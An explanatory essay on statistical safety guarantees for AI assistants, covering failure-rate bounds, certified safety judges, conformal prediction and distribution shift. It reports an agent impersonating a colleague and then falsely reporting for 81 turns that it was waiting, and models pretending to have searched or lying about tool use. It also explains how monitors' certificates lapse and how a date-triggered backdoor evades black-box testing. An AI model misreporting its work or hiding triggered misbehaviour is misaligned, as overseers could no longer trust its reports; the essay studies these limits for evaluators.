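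Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, argues that a frequentist can still attach a probability to a single interval. Suppose a forecaster must state the chance that an interval contains the true value, under a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. If the forecaster must give the same number every time, the best one is the confidence level. Saying that each interval is correct amounts to forecasting 100%, which scores worse. Lee adds that the forecaster should change the number when the data contain information about whether the interval is correct.

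A clean test does contain such information. In the example, 95% is a good forecast for all 100 limits, since about 95.5 of them are true, but a bad one for the clean results, where only 3 of the 7.5 are true. Lee's method for improving a forecast works when the correction is the same whatever the true value is. Here the correction depends on the failure rate, because a limit of 0.1% is true for every good model and false for every bad one. The forecaster therefore needs to know the mix of models, which is the premise that was missing.

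δ is useful for judging a testing rule before anyone applies it. To decide whether to deploy a model that has just passed the test, the company also needs at least a rough estimate of how good its models tend to be.

### Many certificates

A company can choose a tiny δ because the number of test prompts needed grows slowly as δ shrinks. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million raises the required number of clean answers from about 3,000 to about 13,800. In the example, this would reduce the share of false certificates from 60% to about 0.2%. But a good model that fails on 0.04% of prompts would have only about a 0.4% chance of getting through 13,800 without a failure.

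A company that issues many certificates has good reason to choose a smaller δ. Suppose it tests every release for 20 behaviors and uses a δ of 5% each time. On average, up to one limit per release will be false. If the tests are independent, the chance that a release has at least one false limit can be as high as 64%. After 50 releases, up to 50 of the company's 1,000 certificates could be false. (These are maximums. If the true failure rates are far below the limits, there may be no false certificates at all.)

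The union bound corrects for this by dividing the 5% among the certificates. Each test then needs about 6,000 clean answers for the 20 limits on one release to all hold at once, and about 9,900 for all 1,000 certificates to do so.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Even a very small δ covers only bad luck in sampling. *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023) makes the general point that a stated confidence level requires certainty about the assumptions behind the calculation. Zhao (2026) applies this point to language models in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, arguing that more test results don't correct a biased judge, an unrepresentative set of prompts or a false assumption of independence.

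Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. They were writing about scientific reports that assign tiny probabilities to catastrophes. Such a report gives the probability of a catastrophe X on the condition that its argument A is sound, but the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the reported risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

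Flaws of this kind are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider, which put the chance of one type of disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of a flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, other researchers found that the analysis had not accounted for the fact that people can only observe their own planet if it has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

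A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues argue that this is less likely when the reported probability is extremely small, because almost any other value would be higher.

In the company's case, X is the event that the procedure gives a false limit, and P(X | A) is at most δ. The argument is sound if the draws were independent, the prompts represent the assistant's use, the graders were accurate and the testing software worked. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of these is wrong, and a 10% chance of a false limit if so. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a false limit:

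| Clean answers | δ | Chance of a false limit, with doubt about the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5% | up to 5.1% |
| 6,900 | 0.1% | up to 0.2% |
| 13,800 | 0.0001% | up to 0.1% |

Doubt about the assumptions adds little to the risk that the guarantee is wrong when the company tests 3,000 prompts, but it accounts for nearly all of that risk at 13,800, where the true risk may be a thousand times the δ on the certificate. Beyond about 7,000 prompts, the company would gain more from checking its graders and its code than from running more tests.

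The same doubt applies to the 1,000 certificates, and the union bound can't correct for it. If all the tests use one automated grader that misses a type of harmful answer, many certificates may be false at once, however small their δ. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people reproduce the calculations and adding independent arguments for the same conclusion. The company could use a second team with its own graders, software and sample of prompts.

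## Whether the guarantee covers the model in use or the method that produced it

The company tested a finished assistant on prompts that had played no part in building it, so its 0.1% is a limit on that assistant's failure rate. Other guarantees use the same two parameters but cover a whole class of models, or only the average result of repeating a procedure. Four types are common:

| Type of guarantee | What holds |
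|---|---|
| Held-out bound | For all but a fraction δ of samples, the limit is true for one model that the tester fixed before looking at the sample |
| Uniform bound | For all but a fraction δ of samples, every model in a class has a risk within the same margin of its average loss on the sample |
| Complexity-based bound | The same, except that simpler models get a smaller margin |
| Average guarantee | The risk is at most ε on average over all the samples that the developer might have drawn for training or calibration |

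A held-out, uniform or complexity-based bound covers the model in use, unless the sample was among the fraction δ for which the bound can fail, while an average guarantee covers only the method. Suppose 99 of every 100 training runs produce an assistant that never fails, and the other run produces one that fails on 10% of prompts. The method's average failure rate is 0.1%, but anyone who gets the bad assistant faces a rate 100 times as high. A company that knows only the average can still use *Markov's inequality*, which implies that at most 5% of runs have a failure rate of 2% or more. The company can therefore be at least 95% confident that its assistant's failure rate is below 2%, which is 20 times the average.

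### Why counting models fails

Developers would like to get a limit from their training data, because then they wouldn't have to set any aside for testing. But training selects a model for doing well on exactly those examples, so a low error rate on them is partly a result of the selection. The union bound corrects for this by making the limit hold for every model that training could have selected. With 1,000 candidate assistants, this raised the number of clean prompts from 3,000 to 9,900. For a class of |H| models, the number of examples that the selected model must get through without an error is

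m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, is a string of 32 billion bits. There are 2^(32 billion) such strings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 billion. For an ε of 1%, the developer would need about 2.2 trillion labeled examples. If the model makes some errors on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality applies instead, and the developer would need about 110 trillion examples for a margin of one percentage point. The choice of δ makes almost no difference at this scale, since ln(1/δ) adds 3 to a number in the billions.

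BeaverTails, a public dataset of AI answers with human safety labels, has about 300,000 training examples. With that many examples, the formula gives an upper limit of about 74,000 on a failure rate that can't exceed 1. Learning theorists call such a bound *vacuous*. For a yes-or-no task, a limit above 50% is also useless, because random guessing is wrong only half the time.

A vacuous bound isn't evidence that the model is bad. The class of all 32-billion-bit models includes some that label every BeaverTails example correctly and get everything else wrong. The bound is based on a count that includes these models, so it has to allow for training having selected one of them.

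### Smaller margins for simpler models

The union bound allows δ to be divided unequally among the models. Before seeing the data, the developer can assign each model h a fraction P(h) of δ, as long as the fractions add up to no more than 1. The limit for h then has to hold with probability 1 − δP(h), so models with larger fractions get lower limits.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, apply this idea to programs that a language model writes from examples of what the program should do. With confidence 1 − δ, a program that reproduces all N randomly drawn examples has an error rate of at most (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/N, where P is the probability the language model assigned to the program in advance. If P is one in a million, about 1,700 examples are enough to limit the error rate to 1% at 95% confidence. If every program has the same probability,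 the bound reduces to the counting formula.

For models that make some errors, the corresponding formula is the *compression bound*:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

- R(h) is the model's risk, and R̂(h) is its average loss on the m training examples.
- Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss, which is 1 for a yes-or-no error.
- ln(1/δ) is the usual allowance for an unrepresentative sample.
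- ln(1/P(h)) is the price of choosing h after seeing the data. For a model that the developer fixed in advance, P(h) can be 1, the term disappears, and the result is a held-out bound.

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, by which the probability that a given model's risk exceeds its average loss by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²/Δ²). Setting this equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives the margin in the formula. The probability that at least one model's risk exceeds its limit is then at most the sum of all the δP(h), which is no more than δ.

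"Compression" refers to the usual way of choosing P. The developer fixes a file format for models in advance and gives each model a share of 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits in its file. These shares add up to at most 1 if no valid file is the beginning of another. Each bit adds 0.69 to ln(1/P(h)), so the margin depends on the number of bits per training example. A margin of 10 percentage points requires about 35 examples per bit.

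*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this to randomized models. Instead of one model, the developer has a probability distribution Q over models and draws a new one from Q for each input. In the version that Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) give in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, for a loss between 0 and 1,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / 2m )

R(Q) and R̂(Q) are now averages over the models in Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. If Q always picks the same model h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)). If many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, Q can spread over all of them, which lowers the divergence because Q no longer has to specify each weight precisely.

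In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to compute non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. But their networks were randomized, and the bound limits the average error over random draws of the weights. A company that deploys one network with fixed weights needs a further argument that this network is no worse than the average before it can use such a bound.

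### Certificates for safety judges

Earlier compression bounds for large language models limited the models' error in predicting the next token. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) instead certified judges that label the prompts or outputs of other AI systems as safe or unsafe. The loss is 1 when the judge's label differs from the human one, so a certificate limits how often the judge is wrong, not how often the system it monitors does harm.

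Lamb and colleagues started from five existing judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, and adapted each to four datasets. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of added numbers, called an *adaptor*. They then rounded the trained numbers to 2 or 4 bits each, compressed the result, counted the bits, and measured the judge's errors on the data used to train the adaptor. The bits of the original model don't count, because its weights don't depend on the sample. If the original model had been trained on the same examples, the certificates would be invalid, but they know of no such overlap. Their PAC-Bayes bound for a single fixed judge gives limits about 1.5 percentage points lower on average than the compression bound.

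Most developers use an adaptor called LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's weight matrices. On BeaverTails, the LoRA files were between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. With 300,567 examples, the compression bound adds a margin of 96 percentage points to the judge's training error rate even for the smallest file. The certificates for standard LoRA were vacuous for every judge on every dataset.

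Lamb and colleagues therefore designed a much smaller adaptor, LoRA-GT, which trains as few as one number per layer. For a judge with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the smallest version takes 64 bits for the numbers and 16 for a scale that they all share, plus a little overhead. These are the results for the five judges at 95% confidence:

| Dataset | Training examples | Test error with LoRA | Test error with LoRA-GT | Certified limit with LoRA-GT |
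|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certified limits are close to the actual error rates. But each LoRA-GT judge had an error rate 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the LoRA version of the same judge. LoRA-XS, an adaptor of intermediate size, got limits of 96% to 99.6% on Egida, which are below 100% but higher than the error rate from guessing.

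An ordinary held-out test would have given tighter limits on error for the better judges. The researchers had kept 196 labeled Egida cases for measuring test error. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the LoRA judges' results on those cases gives limits of about 20% to 23%, even after correcting for reporting the best of several versions. On BeaverTails, with 33,396 test cases, the same calculation gives about 15%. Lamb and colleagues ran their own comparison, in which they took the held-out examples out of the training data. The held-out bounds were tighter once they reserved about 10% of the data on the two small datasets and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two methods' bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other.

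Lamb and colleagues reply that held-out bounds don't account for a model's complexity, so they can't explain why some models generalize better than others. That is a good reason for theorists to study complexity-based bounds, but a few hundred extra labels are usually more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a judge. The exception is a developer with so little labeled data that setting any aside would noticeably weaken the judge.

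### The certified model is the compressed one

In these experiments, the certificate for the safety judge covers the LoRA-GT judge after rounding, though a developer may assume it covers the most accurate version. The LoRA judge, which makes fewer errors, has no useful certificate, and neither does the LoRA-GT judge before rounding. Rounding changes behavior, though often not by much. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard on Egida, it raised the test error from 19.4% to 20.4%.

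The developer can extend a certificate to another version by running both judges on fresh cases and counting how often they disagree, which doesn't require any human labels. The uncertified judge's error rate can exceed the certified one's by at most the rate of disagreement, so the resulting limit is only useful if the two judges nearly always agree.

Choosing the model with the lowest certified limit can also mean choosing a worse model. For the same Llama Guard on Egida, the version with the lowest limit (39.4%) had a test error of 20.4%, while the version that did best on a validation set had a test error of 16.8% and a limit of 56.8%. The two versions differed by only seven errors on 196 test cases, and the two ways of choosing gave similar test errors on average over the four datasets.

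Madras and colleagues found a sharper conflict when they certified prompts instead of weights. They searched for instructions that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech, and set P(h) to the probability that a language model gave the instruction's text. The short prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a test error of 11.2% and a limit of 46.8% at 90% confidence. A longer prompt, optimized for accuracy alone, had the lowest training error (8.7%), but its limit was 163% because long, specific text is improbable.

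### After an update

Lamb and colleagues list what has to stay the same between certification and use. Besides the judge, the list includes the monitored AI system's weights, its decoding settings (which control how it picks tokens), its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) and the mix of prompts that users send. These all affect the cases that the judge sees, so updating the monitored system voids the judge's certificate even if the judge itself hasn't changed. The Egida certificates cover the mixture of ten models that wrote the dataset's answers, so they don't carry over to any one of those models.

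To renew a certificate, the developer has to run the judge once over a labeled sample of the new cases. Nobody used that sample to choose the judge, so it is held out, and the developer can apply the simpler bound and get a lower limit with no penalty for complexity.

Complexity-based bounds have an advantage when the developer changes only the judge. The bound holds for all judges at once, so the developer can switch to another compressed version and calculate its limit from the original sample. Recording which of 1,000 configurations the developer chose adds at most 10 bits to the file. A held-out bound covers such a switch only if the tester planned for it.

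The company's 0.1% limit applies to the assistant as tested, including its system prompt, decoding settings and any filters. If an engineer edits the system prompt, the limit still holds for the old version, which is no longer in use. If the company could show that graders give the old and new versions different verdicts on at most 0.1% of prompts, the new version's limit would be 0.2%. But showing that takes another 3,000 prompts with no difference in verdicts, which is as much work as a new test.

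### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a popular way to add guarantees to a finished model, and its standard guarantee is an average one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the method with an image classifier that gives a probability to each possible label. Instead of a single label, the system outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time:

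1. The developer takes 1,000 labeled images that the classifier has not seen, called the *calibration set*.
2. Each image gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 901st smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, the system outputs every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

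The score of a new image's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 901 with probability 901/1,001, or just over 90%. The argument works for any classifier, but a bad one produces sets too large to be of much use.

The 90% is an average over both new images and calibration sets, whereas a deployed system has one threshold from one calibration set. Its true *coverage*, the share of new images for which the set contains the right label, depends on which 1,000 images the developer happened to draw. Vladimir Vovk showed in 2012 that, if there are no ties between scores, this coverage follows a Beta distribution:

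coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage is typically between 88% and 92% with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%. About 96% of the distribution of coverage lies in that range, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). Nearly half of all systems calibrated this way have a true coverage below 90%. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration examples, and *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports a spread of about half a percentage point either way for 10,000 examples.

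A shortfall of two percentage points may not matter much when the target is 90%, but the difference is more serious for rare failures. Suppose the company adds a filter that gives each answer a harm score and blocks answers at or above some threshold. The company runs 999 prompts and sets the threshold at the lowest score of any harmful answer, so the filter blocks every harmful answer in the sample. By the ranking argument, the average failure rate of filters set this way is at most 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. But the chance that a particular filter has a failure rate above 0.1% can be as high as 0.999^999, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, the same number as in the zero-failure bound.

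### Guarantees for one calibration set

The *training-conditional* version of conformal prediction replaces the average over calibration sets with a confidence level:

Pr over calibration sets [ coverage ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that this is the PAC form, with coverage in place of the failure rate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that developers can get this guarantee by running the same procedure with a stricter target. The Beta distribution gives the target at which only a fraction δ of calibration sets would give coverage below 1 − α. With 1,000 calibration examples, a developer who wants 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage has to aim for about 91.5%. The developer then uses the 916th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 901st, which makes the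 prediction sets slightly larger.

The stronger guarantee requires independent draws, while the average version only requires that the order of the examples carries no information. The stronger guarantee also requires calibration examples that are separate from the training data. *Full* conformal prediction uses the same examples for both, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that the stronger guarantee can then fail. They construct a scoring rule for which, with a 90% target and a large sample, close to 10% of training sets produce a system whose output never contains the right label. They designed this rule for the proof and don't expect ordinary scoring rules to behave this way. Even with this rule, the average guarantee holds, because the other training sets make up for the failures.

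The label "PAC" doesn't specify what a guarantee averages over. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) gives two-parameter bounds on coverage for individual inputs, but some of them still average over calibration sets.

### Risk control

Conformal methods also work for losses other than leaving out the correct label, and these methods too have an average version and a PAC version. *Conformal risk control* applies to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious, such as the share of harmful passages that a filter misses. The developer picks the least cautious setting whose average loss on the calibration set is at or below a cutoff slightly under the target. With 1,000 calibration examples, a target of 10% and a maximum loss of 1, the cutoff is 9.91%. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

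A *risk-controlling prediction* meets the stricter condition that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the chosen setting has a risk of at most α. The method in *Learn then Test* (2021) achieves this for any loss, including losses that sometimes rise as the system becomes more cautious. As Angelopoulos and Bates describe it, the developer lists the candidate settings and, for each one, starts from the hypothesis that its risk is above α. The calibration data give each hypothesis a *p-value*, which is an upper bound on the probability of a result at least this good if the hypothesis were true. The developer keeps only the settings with a p-value below δ divided by the number of settings listed. By the union bound, the probability that all the remaining settings have a risk of at most α is at least 1 − δ.

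Suppose the company wants to choose among ten system prompts and ten filter thresholds, which makes 100 combinations. If the target is 0.1%, the p-value for a combination with no failures in n prompts is (1 − 0.001)^n. It has to be below 5% divided by the number of combinations, or 0.05%, which takes about 7,600 prompts. Since each system prompt leads to different answers, the graders would have to check about 76,000 answers. The company could then deploy whichever of the combinations that pass the test users find most helpful, and the 0.1% limit would apply to that assistant.

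## The distribution over which failures are counted

The failure rate of the company's assistant depends on the distribution of prompts. Suppose it gives a harmful answer to 5% of questions about drug doses and to no other prompts. If 1% of the prompts in the log are about doses, the failure rate on the log is 0.05%. On a red-team set that contains only dose questions, the rate is 5%. For a nurse who asks about doses in one prompt out of five, it is 1%. Only the rate on the log is below the company's limit of 0.1%.

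Real differences can be larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports two sets of rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An automated grader found disallowed graphic violence in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. On prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, the rate was 16.9%, more than 1,200 times as high. But a hard test set doesn't always overstate the rate. The rate for help with non-violent crime was 11.4 per 100,000 in ordinary traffic and 0.0% on the difficult prompts.

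Which model is better can depend on the distribution. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, replies that helped with violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in ordinary traffic, but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts. A test set built from one model's failures is especially hard for that model, which is one reason to distrust such comparisons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), older models do worse on its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) partly because the attackers wrote those prompts to defeat those models.

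Even "ordinary traffic" needs a definition. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't agreed to the use of their data. A limit on the failure rate computed from their sample would apply only to the remaining traffic.

### The unit of counting

A failure rate also depends on what counts as one trial. Suppose a user has 1,000 conversations a year, each with five replies of 200 tokens, and a conversation contains at most one failure. A rate of 0.1% per conversation is then the same as one failure per 5,000 replies, or one per million tokens. If conversations fail independently, the chance that the user meets at least one failure during the year is

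1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 = 63%

Without independence, the average is still one failure per user per year, but the share of users who meet a failure can be almost anything:

| How the failures are spread | Users who meet at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| Exactly one for each user | 100% |
| Independently | 63% |
| In blocks of ten conversations that all fail or all succeed | 9.5% |
| In every conversation of a few users, and in no others | 0.1% |

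Real data tend to cluster. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that signs of a user becoming emotionally attached to ChatGPT appear in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of weekly users. These are signs in conversations, not failures of the model. If the average user sent 50 messages a week and the signs occurred independently across messages, about 1.5% of users would show them. At the same message rate, the reported 0.15% would mean that each affected user accounts for an average of about ten such messages.

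The company drew individual prompts from its log, so its limit is 0.1% per prompt. If conversations contain five prompts on average, at most 0.5% of conversations contain a failure. Failures don't need to be independent for this conversion to hold, because the average number of failures per conversation is the rate per prompt multiplied by the average number of prompts. But the company must test each prompt with the conversation that led up to it. Williams and colleagues do this by keeping a real conversation up to a randomly chosen user message and having the new model write the next reply.

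Attackers can try repeatedly, so it is natural to count failures per series of attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. If each attack had a 1% chance of success and the attacks were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. The attackers in this test adjust their strategy to the model's answers, so even a correct success rate for single attempts wouldn't be enough to determine how often a series succeeds.

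### Steps in an agent's run

An AI agent works through a task in steps, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A tester would record one failure here when counting runs, but could record dozens when counting steps.

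Errors that occur early in a run but show symptoms later seem to be common. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically came 18% of the way through. A language model annotated the runs, which makes the exact figure less certain. In 37 of the 88 runs that people also labeled, the model placed the error before the step they had marked as decisive.

This dependence can make a test look much stronger than it is. Suppose a tester checks 3,000 steps from 30 runs and finds no failures. If the steps were independent, the limit on the failure rate would be 0.1% per step. But if each run fails either at every step or at none, the tester has only 30 independent observations, and the limit on the share of failing runs is 9.5%.

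Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the dependence directly. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word after another and asked for a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. With a constant 99% accuracy per step and independent errors, a model would have about even odds of completing 69 steps without an error. To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they put in, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Even with a perfect record, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

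Earlier mistakes affect how many errors follow, but not the chance that a run contains at least one error, which depends only on steps with no mistakes before them. Accuracy also drops over a run even when every earlier step was correct. That drop makes a first error more likely, so a tester who extrapolates from the opening steps will underestimate how many long runs contain an error.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that standard PAC theory isn't directly applicable to agents. They propose three layers of checks. One compares the agent's plan with its instructions and rules, another confirms that the agent is in surroundings where it is allowed to act, and the last monitors its actions. They give three reasons why PAC theory doesn't fit:

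- **Dependent steps.** Each step depends on what came before, so the steps in a run aren't independent samples.
- **Accumulating uncertainty.** Each layer has its own estimated failure rate, and the uncertainties add up. If testers show a limit of 0.1% for each layer at 95% confidence, the union bound gives only 0.3% for the whole system, at 85% confidence.
- **Shared flaws.** If several layers use the same language model, one flaw can make them all fail together.

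Shared flaws make this bound too cautious, as Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge. If each of the three layers fails 1% of the time, the union bound allows up to a 3% chance that at least one fails. If they always fail together, the true chance is 1%. With a backup layer, such as the company's output filter, shared flaws make the estimate too optimistic.

Dependence between steps is a serious problem only if the tester counts steps rather than whole runs. Bensalem and colleagues also object that the same instructions can lead to different plans each time. A failure rate can average over that variation, just as it averages over the assistant's random choice of words. If a tester draws 3,000 tasks independently, resets the environment before each one and finds no run with a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% per run, however much the steps within a run depend on each other.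 The drawback is that the tester has to complete 3,000 runs, each of which may involve hundreds of actions. The runs also have to be independent, which they aren't if the agent keeps a memory between tasks or works on the same live system.

### Moving a limit to different traffic

If the prompts in use come from a different distribution than the prompts in the test, the company needs some measure of the difference. One measure is the *total variation distance*. For test distribution P and deployment distribution Q, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs:

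TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If the assistant always fails on some prompts and never on others, the failing prompts are one such set. Their share of the traffic can therefore grow by at most TV(P, Q). *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives the general result for any loss between 0 and 1:

risk on Q ≤ risk on P + TV(P, Q)

If the distance is at most 0.01, the company's limit rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. The extra percentage point allows for the worst case, in which all the added prompts lead to failures.

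The other simple measure is the *density ratio* Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times as common an input x is in use as it was in testing. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) notes that statisticians often assume a limit on this ratio when they want to know how sensitive a result is to a change in the population. If no input is more than c times as common, then each input's contribution to the failure rate grows by at most a factor of c, so

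risk on Q ≤ c × risk on P

With c = 5, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

Which inequality gives the better limit depends on how the traffic changes:

| Change in traffic | Total variation | Largest ratio | Limit from total variation | Limit from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts grow from 10% to 50%, with the mix within each type unchanged | 0.4 | 5 | 40.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% of prompts are of a kind that never occurred in the log | 0.01 | Infinite | 1.1% | None |

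A single new input makes the ratio infinite. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of a variable that takes n values equally often in training and n + 1 values equally often in testing. With n = 999, the distributions differ by only 0.001 in total variation, but the ratio for the new value has a zero denominator. A tester can combine the two approaches by treating the new inputs separately. If they make up 1% of traffic and no other input is more than five times as common as in training, the limit is 0.5% plus 1%, or 1.5%.

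More testing helps only with the ratio. If c is 5, the company can restore its 0.1% limit by testing 15,000 prompts without a failure instead of 3,000. If it knows only that the total variation is at most 0.01, the limit stays just above 1% even after 3 million prompts without a failure.

Both inequalities require a number that the company usually doesn't have. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that a small deployment sample can't provide an upper limit on the total variation if the documents could be anything. Most prompts are unique, so two samples from the same log may have hardly any prompts in common. A tester can compare the prompts' topics, lengths or languages instead, but a difference in one of these only shows that the total variation is at least that large, and finding no difference doesn't show that it is small.

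The company can sometimes work out the ratio from how it changes its service. Suppose it withdraws the assistant from some customers, and those who remain sent a fifth of the logged prompts. If they keep using the assistant as before, no prompt becomes more than five times as common.

Neither inequality covers a change in what counts as a failure. If regulators withdraw a drug, an answer recommending it may become harmful even though users ask the same questions. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on systems that answer only when they are confident enough, finds that reweighting the old data can't correct for such a change, because the inputs look the same as before. With 2,000 test inputs, monitoring detected a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

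### How much ordinary traffic changes

Evidence from ChatGPT suggests that changes in ordinary conversation often have a modest effect. Williams and colleagues used conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. Their worst prediction, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Most of the large errors came from differences between the testing software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

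In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to estimate rates of misbehavior in recent ChatGPT traffic. On average, the estimates were within a factor of about three of the actual rates. But for six kinds of misbehavior connected with agentic work, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Few people were using chatbots for such work when the WildChat conversations took place.

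These factors are estimates from past changes, and future changes could have larger ones. The company could multiply its 0.1% by 2.5 to get a plausible guess of 0.25%, but it couldn't attach 95% confidence to that figure.

### A rare prompt that spreads

Suppose a particular prompt makes up one in a million of the prompts in the log, and the assistant always gives it a harmful answer. A test of 3,000 prompts has a 0.3% chance of including it. With a million conversations a day, the prompt causes about one failure a day. Then someone posts it online, and the next day 10,000 people try it. It now makes up about 1% of traffic and causes 10,000 failures, ten times as many as the company's limit would allow on an average day.

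In general, if a prompt comes to make up a share s of traffic, the failure rate becomes

(1 − s) × R + s × p

where R is the failure rate on the other prompts and p is the chance of a harmful answer to this one, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. The total variation in this example is about 0.01, so the limit of 1.1% still holds, and the actual rate nearly reaches it. The density ratio is 10,000, which gives a useless limit of 1,000%.

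A prompt that nearly always gets a safe answer can still get a harmful one when many people send it. If the probability p of a harmful answer is one in 10,000 and 10,000 people send the prompt, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

People often share jailbreaks because they work, so traffic tends to shift toward the few prompts that cause failures.

The company's certificate remains true of the log, where the prompt was one in a million, but it doesn't limit the failure rate on the day 10,000 people send the prompt. Once the company knows about the prompt, it can test that prompt separately. If it changes the assistant and all 3,000 test answers to the prompt are then safe, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that prompt is at most 0.1%.

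### A condition that never occurs in the test

Suppose the assistant's system prompt includes the current date. The assistant behaves well until January 1, 2028, and after that gives a harmful answer to every prompt. None of the logged prompts has a date that late, so no test on the log will find a failure, even if it uses 3 billion prompts.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes such cases with a formula for the failure rate in use:

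p × ℓ₁ + (1 − p) × ℓ₀

Here p is how often the condition holds in use, ℓ₁ is the failure rate when it holds, and ℓ₀ is the failure rate when it doesn't. If the condition never holds in the test, the results depend only on ℓ₀. A perfectly safe assistant and one that fails only after 2027 are then equally likely to produce clean results, and no analysis of the results can distinguish them. If someone tossed a coin to decide which of the two to test, the tester's best guess would be wrong half the time. If the condition held for one test prompt in a million, the best guess after 3,000 prompts would still be wrong 49.85% of the time.

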